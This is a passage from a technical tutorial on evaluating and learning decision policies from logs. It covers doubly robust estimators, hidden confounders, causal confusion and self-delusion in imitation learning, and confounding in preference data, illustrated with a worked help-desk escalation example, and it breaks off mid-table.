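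Hats mark estimated quantities. For a single outcome at the end, set $D_3 = Y$ and work backwards through $k = 2$ and $k = 1$:

$$D_k = \hat V_k(H_k) + \hat\rho_k\big[D_{k+1} - \hat Q_k(H_k, A_k)\big].$$

Here $\hat Q_k$ is the predicted outcome of the action taken, and $\hat V_k(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\hat Q_k(h, a)$ is the predicted outcome of the policy's own action. The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all cases. Written out for two decisions,

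$$D_1 = \hat V_1 + \hat\rho_1(\hat V_2 - \hat Q_1) + \hat\rho_1\hat\rho_2(Y - \hat Q_2).$$

For a ticket with the question, a bad turn, an escalation and a solution, correct models give $D_1 = 0.74 + 2(0.5 - 0.74) + 2.5(1 - 0.5) = 1.51$. The bad turn lowers the prediction, and the solution raises it. Tickets without the question have $\hat\rho_1 = 0$ and contribute 0.74.

The estimator has two chances to be right. Suppose first that the weights are correct and the outcome model is arbitrary. For any function $\hat Q_k$,

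$$E[\rho_k \hat Q_k(H_k, A_k) \mid H_k] = \sum_a \mu(a \mid H_k)\frac{\pi(a \mid H_k)}{\mu(a \mid H_k)}\hat Q_k(H_k, a) = \hat V_k(H_k).$$

The predictions that the formula adds then equal, on average, the weighted predictions it subtracts. They cancel, leaving $E[\rho_1\rho_2 Y]$, the inverse probability weighting formula.

Now suppose that the outcome models are correct and the weights are arbitrary. Among cases with the same history and action, $Y - Q_2$ averages zero, and so does $V_2 - Q_1$. They still average zero after being multiplied by the wrong weights, because the weights depend only on the history and the action. This leaves only $E[V_1]$, which is the g-formula.

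For every ticket in the log, the wrong outcome model predicts 0.6 and the wrong propensities give escalation a probability of 0.5.

| | Correct propensities | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Constant outcome model | 0.74 | 0.81 |

With the constant model and the correct weights, the weighted tickets contain 740 successes, while the model predicts 600. This gives a correction of 0.14 and an estimate of $0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74$. With the wrong propensities, each of the 380 matching tickets has a weight of 4, for a weighted total of 1,520. These contain 1,120 weighted successes, while the model predicts 912, so the estimate is $0.6 + 0.208 \approx 0.81$.

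The error when both are wrong has a useful form:

$$E[D_1] - V(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} E\Big[\hat\rho_{1:k-1}\sum_a \pi(a \mid H_k)\Big(1 - \frac{\mu(a \mid H_k)}{\hat\mu(a \mid H_k)}\Big)\big(\hat Q_k(H_k, a) - Q_k(H_k, a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat\rho_{1:k-1}$ is the product of the earlier weights. Each term multiplies an error in the propensity by an error in the outcome model, so it vanishes if either error is zero. In the log this product is $(1 - 0.8/0.5)(0.6 - 0.5) = -0.06$ after a bad turn and $(1 - 0.75/0.5)(0.6 - 0.8) = 0.10$ otherwise. The average, $0.2 \times (-0.06) + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.068$, is the gap between 0.74 and the unrounded estimate of 0.808.

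Combining the two wrong models helped somewhat in this case. The constant model alone gives 0.60, and plain weighting with the wrong propensities gives an impossible success rate of 1.12. The error in the combined estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is very small when both are small. But estimating a propensity at a hundredth of its true value magnifies any error in the outcome model about a hundredfold.

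### When both models are slightly wrong

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) tested this situation on the simplest such problem, estimating an average when about half the outcomes are missing. Evaluating a single decision is closely related, since the outcome under an action is missing for every case that received a different one. The simulation generated data with a true average of 210 from four variables, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of those variables and fitted ordinary linear and logistic regressions to them. Both models were wrong, but both seemed to fit well. In a typical sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

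These are the results over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 cases with both models wrong:

| Method | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, with an added correction | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust, with a weighted regression | −2.99 | 3.33 | 2.98 |

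When either model was correct, the doubly robust estimates had almost no bias, as the theory predicts. When both were slightly wrong, every doubly robust method that Kang and Schafer tried did worse than the plain regression. They disagreed with Bang and Robins, who had argued that analysts should routinely use a doubly robust estimator because it gives them two chances to be nearly right.

In *Comment*, one of several replies the journal published, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) blamed highly variable weights. They reran the simulation and found that 2 of the 1,000 samples accounted for most of the variance of the worst doubly robust estimator. In one of those samples, a case that should have had a weight of about 39 received a weight of 17,068, and the estimate was −2,213 when the true average was 210. If the outcome had been success or failure, that one case could have pushed the success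 rate estimated by plain weighting above 1,700%. They concluded that when weights vary this much, keeping an estimate within the possible range matters more than making it exactly unbiased.

They also reversed the simulation, keeping the same population and the same wrong models but hiding the outcomes of the other half. The mean squared error was 26.62 for plain regression and between 8.94 and 11.53 for the doubly robust methods. Plain weighting, the worst method in the original simulation with an error of 41,452, was now the best with 6.43. The ranking of the methods depended on which half of the outcomes was missing, which an analyst with real data can't change and often can't diagnose.

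Kang and Schafer (2007), in their *Rejoinder*, agreed that nobody should rely on outcome regression uncritically. It had done well in their example because its positive and negative errors on the missing cases nearly cancelled out. They recommended checking whether the outcome model's errors change with the propensity and improving the model if they do. In another *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) wrote that a few small propensities often cause poor results in practice. They suggested a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone where the estimated propensity is very small and the doubly robust formula elsewhere.

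Robins and colleagues proposed fitting several propensity models and several outcome models and computing the estimate for every pair. If a propensity model is correct, the estimates that use it should agree, apart from chance, whichever outcome model is paired with it. The same holds for a correct outcome model paired with different propensity models. In the small grid for the support log, the estimates agree along the correct row and column, with a discrepancy between 0.74 and 0.81 elsewhere. The check is weaker in practice because noisy estimates can seem to agree when both models are wrong.

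The critics and defenders of double robustness agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both found that extreme weights can ruin an estimate, and neither thought one estimator was best everywhere. Later estimators reduced the problem. Rotnitzky, Lei and colleagues (2012) report in *Improved double-robust estimation in missing data and causal inference models* that newer doubly robust estimators can be much more efficient than the usual ones when the outcome model is wrong. For a log of agent decisions, it seems sensible to check the largest weights first and report the outcome-model, weighted and doubly robust estimates together.

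### Flexible models, cross-fitting and targeted learning

An analyst can reduce the risk of wrong models by using flexible ones, such as neural networks or boosted trees. Their errors usually shrink slowly as the number of cases, $n$, grows, but the resulting error in the estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors. According to Robins and colleagues, under suitable conditions the usual large-sample theory holds if each model's error shrinks a little faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 cases, two errors of $10{,}000^{-1/4} = 0.1$ have a product of 0.01, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error.

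Flexible models can also fail by memorising the data. If the outcome model has memorised all 1,000 outcomes in the support log, $Y - \hat Q_2$ is zero on every ticket, so the correction vanishes however wrong the model is about actions that staff did not take.

Cross-fitting prevents this by never applying a model to the cases used to fit it. The analyst splits the log in two, fits the models on one half and computes $D_1$ on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Jiang and Li use this procedure for the outcome model, with two or more parts, and show that the estimate stays unbiased when the propensities are known. Cross-fitting also uses every case in the estimate, unlike a single split. Each part should contain whole conversations, or whole customers if one customer can open several tickets. The target policy must not have been trained on the evaluation cases either,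 or it may look good because it fits chance patterns in them.

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, with episodes of 100 steps. With a good split of the data between fitting and evaluation, the estimator beat both weighting methods for all four target policies. In a sailing problem, self-normalised weighting was just as good for two of the four. The logging policy's probabilities were known in these tests, so the benefit came from lower variance, not from protection against errors in those probabilities.

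Targeted maximum likelihood, which Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced in 2006, makes the correction inside the outcome model. The analyst fits a model, adjusts it slightly until its weighted errors average zero, and then applies the g-formula to the adjusted model. One version adds a single number to the model's predictions. For the constant model of 0.6, that number is 0.14 with the correct weights, so the estimate is 0.74. If the model can predict only success rates between 0 and 1, the final estimate stays in that range.

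The details of the adjustment matter when the weights are extreme. One method in Kang and Schafer's simulation added the inverse of the estimated propensity to the regression as an extra variable, which Robins and colleagues note is a form of targeted maximum likelihood. When both the propensity model and the outcome regression were wrong, the method's root-mean-square error was about 230,000 in estimating an average of 210. In a typical sample, the extra variable reached 80 among cases with known outcomes and 1,800 among cases with missing outcomes, so the regression had to extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit it.

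### Longer sequences and double reinforcement learning

Multiplying weights over many decisions soon leaves a few cases with nearly all the weight. The analyst can sometimes avoid the multiplication. In the support log, the chance of success depends on the turn and the second action but not on whether staff asked the question. The analyst can therefore also use tickets without the question to estimate how well escalation works after a bad turn.

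The analyst can then compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the target policy and in the log. A bad turn followed by an escalation occurs in 20% of tickets under the policy and 32% in the log, so each such ticket has a weight of $0.20/0.32 = 0.625$. Tickets with neither a bad turn nor an escalation make up 80% under the policy and 45% in the log, so each has a weight of $0.80/0.45 \approx 1.78$. The weighted successes are $160 \times 0.625 + 360 \times (0.80/0.45) = 740$, and the estimate is again 0.74. But this calculation uses 770 tickets instead of 380, and the largest weight falls from 2.67 to 1.78.

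Nathan Kallus and Masatoshi Uehara combined such ratios with a Q-function in a method they called double reinforcement learning. Their estimators are doubly robust and use cross-fitting so that flexible models can estimate both the ratio and the Q-function. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the two in a similar way for tasks with no fixed end, and its estimate is accurate if either part is. Estimating the ratio is also hard. Van der Laan and Kallus propose a method that builds up the ratio by repeated fitting. It requires that the chosen type of model can represent the true ratio, but it does not require Bellman completeness.

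The gain depends on the state containing everything relevant. If a clarifying question makes some customers less patient, and this lowers the chance that an escalation succeeds, we can't use tickets without the question to estimate what escalation would achieve after one. Pooling the two kinds of ticket would bias the weights. An analyst who keeps the full history as the state avoids this assumption but has to multiply the weights again.

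### Confidence intervals

Each ticket has its own $D_1$, so the standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of tickets. The results below are for the support log, with correct models and known propensities.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.038 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.022 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
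| Doubly robust | 0.022 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Doubly robust, with the ratios that pool tickets | 0.017 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Running the policy on 1,000 new tickets | 0.014 | 0.71 to 0.77 |

Self-normalising works nearly as well as the outcome model here, because the log records little that helps to predict success. Jiang and Li prove that, without an assumption linking different histories, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q-function. An analyst with this log can therefore get well below 0.022 only by collecting more data or accepting an assumption like the one that allowed the tickets to be pooled.

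The estimates for the policy and for current practice come from the same tickets, so the analyst should compare them by computing $D_1 - Y$ for each ticket. The average difference is 0.076, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.11.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, a stricter bound, uses only the range of possible values. It gives 0.62 to 0.86 for the doubly robust estimate, which is too wide to show that the policy beats current practice. Jiang and Li say strict bounds are usually too pessimistic, and they use the normal approximation. They also use intervals to choose between policies, picking the candidate with the highest lower limit and keeping the current policy if no candidate's lower limit exceeds the current policy's value. In Mountain Car, doubly robust intervals led to better choices than weighting intervals did, and were about as safe when the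 candidates were deliberately bad.

The normal approximation is least reliable when weights are extreme. If a rare case with an enormous weight is missing from the log, the interval will be too narrow, and nothing in the data will show it. The interval also doesn't account for bias from a wrong model. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the bias of the plain regression estimate rose from 18% of the estimate's standard deviation with 200 cases to 56% with 1,000, because a larger sample reduces the standard deviation but not the bias.

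### What double robustness does not cover

Double robustness protects against wrong models. It does not protect against missing support or hidden confounders.

Suppose staff never escalated a ticket that had both the question and a bad turn. The policy would escalate all such tickets, which make up 20% of the total, but the log has no outcomes showing what escalation would achieve on them. The doubly robust formula still returns an estimate. If the outcome model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for those tickets, the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.64 = 0.76$, and if it predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.70. The correction can't help, because the log has no outcomes to compare with these predictions.

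A hidden confounder can bias the estimates without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose that escalation has no effect, and that after a bad turn staff escalated the customers who sounded more willing to try again, but nobody recorded how willing they sounded. Those customers would have succeeded 50% of the time with or without escalation, and the others 30%. The log would contain the same 1,000 rows. The propensities would be correct given the recorded history, the outcome model would fit every cell, and all the methods would still estimate the policy's value at 0.74. The true value would be 0.732, because staff would solve 46% of tickets after a bad turn whether they escalated or not. This error is small, but the apparent 20-point benefit of escalating after a bad turn would be entirely due to the confounder.

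## Judging whether the decision-makers knew something the log omits

In the last example, a hidden confounder moved the estimated value of a policy by less than one percentage point, but the error can be much larger. If staff act on something the log omits, the worse of two actions can look better, no matter how many tickets the log contains.

### A reason missing from the log

Suppose half of all support tickets are severe and the rest are mild, but the log doesn't record severity. Staff can tell which tickets are severe, perhaps from the customer's voice on the phone, and they escalate 80% of severe tickets and 20% of mild ones. Escalation raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.60 for severe tickets and from 0.90 to 0.95 for mild ones.

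| Severity (not logged) | Escalated | Tickets | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 240 |
| Severe | No | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 95 |
| Mild | No | 400 | 360 |

Escalating every ticket would give a solve rate of $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.775$ and escalating none would give 0.65, so escalation raises the rate by 12.5 points. An analyst who lacks the first column sees only that staff solved 335 of the 500 tickets they escalated (0.67) and 400 of the 500 they did not (0.80), so escalation would appear to lower the rate by 13 points.

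With $U$ for severity, the log gives the first of these quantities and the analyst needs the second:

$$E[Y \mid A = a] = \sum_u P(u \mid a)\,E[Y \mid a, u], \qquad E[Y(a)] = \sum_u P(u)\,E[Y \mid a, u].$$

Severe tickets make up 80% of the escalated tickets, 20% of those that weren't escalated, and 50% of all tickets. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible, so gaps in the log like this one are common.

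Weighting, outcome regression and the doubly robust estimator share this error and estimate the value of never escalating as 0.80. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies of the causes of disease, warns that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding often fails in practice.

### Optimising the log and copying it

The damage depends on what a developer does with the log.

| Policy | Success rate predicted from the log | True success rate |
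|---|---|---|
| Escalate everyone | 0.67 | 0.775 |
| Staff, who see severity | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Clone of the staff, blind to severity | 0.735 | 0.7125 |
| Never escalate | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A learner that maximises logged outcomes never escalates, and scores 0.65. A clone escalates half of all tickets, as staff do, but picks them at random. Half its escalations therefore go to mild tickets, where escalating adds 5 points instead of 20. The clone still beats the outcome-maximising learner by 6 points.

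The clone is safer here because its success rate is an average of the two actions' true success rates, weighted by how often staff took each, so it can't fall below the worse of the two. The optimiser always takes the action with the higher logged success rate, which can be the worse action if the log is confounded. It does better than the clone when the action with the higher logged success rate is truly better. If staff had escalated at random, the logged success rates would have been 0.775 for escalating and 0.65 for the other action, and the optimiser would have escalated everyone and done better than the staff.

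As a compromise, some developers imitate only the successful cases. Of the 735 solved tickets, staff escalated 335, or 46%. A clone trained on those tickets escalates at the same rate and scores 0.707, slightly less than the ordinary clone, because selecting on the outcome introduces a little of the optimiser's bias.

In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) uses the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holidays. A learner trained on sales records may conclude that higher prices always bring higher sales. Shao points out that imitation may still work if the people who set the prices were good at it. State-of-the-art off-policy methods can fail in the same way. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), their performance suffered when a simulated hopping robot had to learn from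 the logged actions of a decision-maker that could see the angle of the robot's thigh joint, which the robot itself could not see.

Cloning the staff also fails when the right action depends on the missing fact. Suppose escalation lowers the success rate of mild tickets from 0.90 to 0.70, and everything else stays the same. Staff then score 0.71, while escalating every ticket, escalating none and cloning the staff all score 0.65. No policy can do better than 0.65 without using severity, so the developer has to find a way to show the agent what the staff saw.

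### Confounders the expert saw and confounders nobody saw

So far the staff knew the missing fact. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate this case from one in which nobody knew it. In their version of the airline example, experts set profit margins with the season and coming events in mind, and the dataset contains neither. Operating costs also move the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the margin. The recorded action is then

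$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded state, $u_t$ is what only the expert saw, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the disturbance that nobody saw.

Something similar happens in a support log if a software fault makes customers' messages arrive twice and also escalates some tickets automatically. Staff never intended those escalations, but a clone would learn to escalate when a message arrives twice.

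An imitator can't see $u_t$, so the best it can do is to take the average of the expert's action given the history $h_t$, which may hold clues such as last week's prices. Call this $\pi_h(h_t)$. Ordinary cloning learns something else:

$$E[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + E[\varepsilon_t \mid h_t].$$

The last term is nonzero because the disturbance also affected the recorded states. A longer history helps the clone estimate the season but does not remove this term.

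Shao and colleagues remove it by assuming that disturbances $k$ steps apart are unrelated. The history up to $k$ steps ago then carries no information about the present disturbance, though it still helps to predict the present state. A variable with these properties is an instrument, a tool that economists have long used against hidden confounders. The policy has to satisfy

$$E[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

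The algorithm first fits a model that generates the next $k$ steps from the old history, then fits the policy to those generated steps.

The team tested it on 40 expert runs of 500 steps each, in a simulated ticket market and with three simulated robots. The robots had to match a changing target speed that only the expert could see, while wind-like noise disturbed them. In the ticket market, ordinary cloning did about as badly as random pricing, and adding history made no real difference. An older method that dealt only with the disturbance did better, and the new algorithm did best. Its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer. When they lasted 20 steps, it did about as well as the older method in the ticket market, since a history that old contains little information about the current season.

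These simulations satisfied the method's assumptions by design. In a real log, an analyst generally can't verify $k$ from the data, and the disturbance may not simply add to the action. Shao and colleagues warn against using the method in much of health care because of the second problem.

A different approach uses a causal diagram, drawn in advance, to decide which recorded variables the imitator should ignore. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated ant in a maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns because wind affects both. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls.

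Ordinary imitation methods had almost no success on a set of such tasks. The team's two new methods, which leave out variables like the compass, averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, but they also practise in the maze, which someone with only a log can't do. Plain cloning with the same variables left out reached 89% of the expert's rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one. It reached 31% with a humanoid body in a medium maze.

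### Causal confusion: when more information makes a clone worse

A clone can fail even when the log contains everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's actions very well. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the network brakes. A network given only the view of the road has to base its braking on pedestrians, and it drives well.

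Support logs can also record side effects of a decision that look like reasons for it. If staff write an internal note just before they escalate, an agent trained to imitate them may learn to escalate only when there is a note, and if it never writes notes itself, it will never escalate.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control problems and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the clone's input. Clones trained this way needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in held-out games better but played worse. The team also cites an earlier driving simulation in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. A developer who judges clones by their accuracy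 on held-out logs would therefore choose the one that performs worse.

Their remedy trains one network to imitate from every possible subset of the variables. It then finds the right subset using information beyond the log, either by running the resulting policies or by asking the expert about situations in which the policies disagree. Running the policies worked within tens of episodes on the two control problems. Asking the expert worked there too, but not on the Atari games.

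Later work has mostly dealt with particular forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses clones that repeat the previous action, using a method that needs no access to the environment during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds misleading variables by controlling the state in which each run starts. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still calls the whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It also mentions a dissenting view that the cause is covariate shift, meaning that a clone's own mistakes lead it into situations that are rare in the log. Whichever explanation is right, a test on held-out expert data will miss the failure.

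Guo and colleagues found a new case in robots whose operators sometimes take over. The resulting data resemble a log of reviewers' edits to a model's drafts. They trained a small module to predict the difference between the operator's action and the one the robot would have taken. They prove that if the module receives the robot's action as an input, its task is equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch, so it doesn't use what the robot could already do. Without that input, a module trained on two hours of human data raised the success rate on a socket-insertion task from 10% to 53%. Those figures compare the robot with and without the module, so they don't isolate the effect of dropping the input.

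### Self-delusion: when a model treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to explain a further difficulty for models that imitate over many steps. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every choice in a log of the expert's choices leads to a prize. A model trained on this log correctly predicts a prize whenever the expert is the one choosing.

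If the model now picks a box itself, it has no idea where the prize is and picks at random. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data a choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which carries no information about the location $\theta$:

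$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \text{ for } \theta = a.$$

Over several steps, the error can stop a model from learning. The team's second example has five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to $0.25/(0.25 + 4 \times 0.75) \approx 0.08$. If the imitator counts its own choice as though the expert had made it, the result is

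$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.33.$$

The loss has made machine 3 look *more* promising. The paper shows three runs of this kind of imitator. In one, the imitator chose machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. In another, it also settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the imitator treated past choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

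Language models imitate text whose writers knew things the model doesn't. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text, and people in the training data who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were right. Similarly, a support agent that guesses the cause of a fault at turn two could treat that guess as established at turn three.

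The hidden fact can also be who made the decision. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-round game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few players who start with a diamond pick two more. A model that imitates the winners will usually start with a heart, although it could win every time by picking three diamonds. In the same way, a log that pools skilled and unskilled staff can make a good first step look bad, because most people who took it handled the next step poorly.

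Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in real language models. Each model kept a running total of numbers that it looked up in a list, and the team planted errors in its earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect also depends on the task, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a counter that only goes up by one in conditions where they failed to maintain the running total. These results show that errors in a model's earlier answers can mislead it, but they don't test Ortega's explanation, because neither task involves an expert with private knowledge.

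Ortega and colleagues could correct self-delusion by letting the model act during training and having the expert show what they would have done instead. They considered the problem open when only a log is available. Once the model acts differently from the expert, the rest of the expert's record no longer applies, and another record that begins with the model's action may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues also note that the problem is small when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

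Douglas and colleagues later proved that a model doesn't need the expert if it trains repeatedly on the results of its own actions. In the limit, this training eliminates self-delusion and leads to the best policy. They confirmed the improvement with small models on simple games, and they suggest that it may be one reason reinforcement learning makes language models more capable. But such training needs feedback on the model's actions, which a fixed log doesn't provide.

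### Preference data

Developers also train language models on records of which of two answers a person preferred. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide further training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that users often both write the prompts and judge the answers. A user's expertise or aims can then affect both the prompt and the judgment.

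Suppose clinicians ask 90% of the questions about drug doses and lay users ask the rest. Technical answers are preferred by 80% of the clinicians and 30% of the lay users, so the log shows a preference for them in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 75\%$ of cases. If the log doesn't record who was asking, a model trained on it will give technical answers to lay users too, though 70% of them prefer plain ones.

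Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a version of this with a well-known dataset of human preferences. In one part, people wrote ordinary requests and judged how helpful the answers were. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. Other researchers had added artificial labels that rated the first part for harmlessness and the second for helpfulness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the type of prompt matched the aim used to judge the answers, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%. They trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each level and tested them on new comparisons.

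The plain model received the aim as an extra input. The adjusted model had a separate output for each aim, and its training discouraged internal features that could be used to predict the aim. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Prompts that match the aim in training | Plain model, matched tests | Plain model, mismatched tests | Adjusted model, matched tests | Adjusted model, mismatched tests |
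|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As prompts and aims became more closely tied, both models improved on familiar combinations and got worse on unfamiliar ones. The adjustment helped as long as the log contained some mismatched cases. When it contained none, the adjusted model did slightly worse than the plain one. This is a failure of positivity, since nobody in the log had judged the mismatched combinations.

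The experiment is also easier than real life, because the models were given each judge's aim, which most preference logs don't record. A developer could break the link between judges' aims and the prompts they see by assigning prompts to judges at random, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard as the gold standard.

### What an analyst can check

The log alone can't show whether there is a hidden confounder. A second help desk could produce a log identical to the one in the hidden-severity example even if severity played no part, staff escalated half of all tickets at random, and escalation really did lower the success rate from 0.80 to 0.67. Yet the best policy at one desk would be the worst at the other. Covariate balance checks, which compare the recorded features of escalated and other tickets, would reveal no problem at either desk. Sensitivity bounds can still show how strong a hidden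 confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The checks below use information from outside the log, and each depends on assumptions about that information.

An analyst can watch the decision-makers at work, ask what they looked at, and compare their answers with the fields in the log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting a short reason along with each preference, and a help desk could do the same for each escalation. An unlogged reason is a problem only if it is also related to the outcome. Escalating a case because a shift is ending may not harm the analysis, but escalating it because the customer sounds desperate probably does. People don't always know what swayed them, and some will give the reason the rules require, so interviews can reveal a hidden confounder but can't rule one out.

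A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any association must come from something else. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes negative control outcomes, which the action can't affect, and negative control exposures, which can't directly affect the outcome. The paper cites a study of flu vaccination in older people that used hospital admissions and deaths outside the flu season as control outcomes. The association between vaccination and hospital admission was virtually the same before the season as during it. The vaccine can't prevent flu when flu isn't circulating, so at least part of the apparent benefit came from differences in health between people who got the vaccine and people who didn't.

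For the help desk, suppose a separate system records whether the customer's app crashed the day before they wrote. The app had crashed for 60% of severe tickets and 20% of mild ones. The crash rate is 52% among escalated tickets and 28% among the others. Escalation can't cause a crash on the previous day, so the two groups must have differed already. Adjusting for the crash record as well helps only a little, because it is a poor measure of severity. Escalation still seems to lower the success rate, from 0.78 to 0.68.

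A negative control can detect a confounder only if the confounder also affects the control. A crash record, for example, can't reveal a confounder that has nothing to do with crashes. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises analysts to list the suspected confounders and the expected direction of the bias before looking for a control that the same confounders affect. It adds that an association can also come from measurement error, missing data or the way cases entered the sample, so a failed check is a reason to investigate further. Passing the check is only weak reassurance, because two biases can cancel out and hide the confounding.

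**Comparing decision-makers with similar caseloads.** If tickets go to whichever worker is free, each worker should get about the same mix of severe and mild ones. Suppose one worker escalates 90% of severe tickets and 30% of mild ones, or 60% overall. Another escalates 70% and 10%, or 40% overall. Together they produce the same log as before, in which escalation seems to lower the solve rate by 13 points. If it really did, the first worker, who escalates 20 points more often, should have a solve rate about 2.6 points lower than the second. Instead, the first worker's rate is 2.5 points higher, at 74.75% compared with 72.25%.

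This comparison needs a lot of data, since even with 4,000 tickets per worker the standard error of the difference is about one point. It also assumes that the workers differ only in how readily they escalate, which would fail if the first worker wrote better answers or received easier tickets. And if every worker judged severity in the same way and escalated at the same rate, the comparison could not detect confounding by severity, however bad it was.

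## Working with a log that omits something

When the checks suggest a hidden confounder, or are inconclusive, the analyst can still work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The analyst can sometimes correct for the confounder using extra data that partly reflect the missing fact, which can include the decision-maker's own choice. Each of these methods replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with a different one, which the analyst usually can't confirm from the log either.

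### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

In 2006 the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of an action. Let $e(h)$ be the propensity given the recorded history, and $e(h,u)$ the propensity given the hidden factor $u$ as well. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(h,u)/(1-e(h,u))}{e(h)/(1-e(h))} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

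If $\Lambda = 1$, the hidden factor does not affect the action. If $\Lambda = 4$, it can multiply or divide the odds of the action by up to 4.

In the log with hidden severity, staff escalated 500 of 1,000 tickets and solved 335 of them, along with 400 of the other 500. The recorded odds of escalation are even, so $\Lambda = 4$ allows true probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. An escalated ticket's weight can therefore be anything from 1.25 to 5, where the naive analysis used 2. The lowest self-normalised estimate gives the smallest weight to every solved ticket and the largest to every failure:

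$$\frac{335 \times 1.25}{335 \times 1.25 + 165 \times 5} = 0.34.$$

Swapping the weights gives the highest estimate, 0.89.

| Policy | Naive estimate | Simple bounds | Tighter bounds | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
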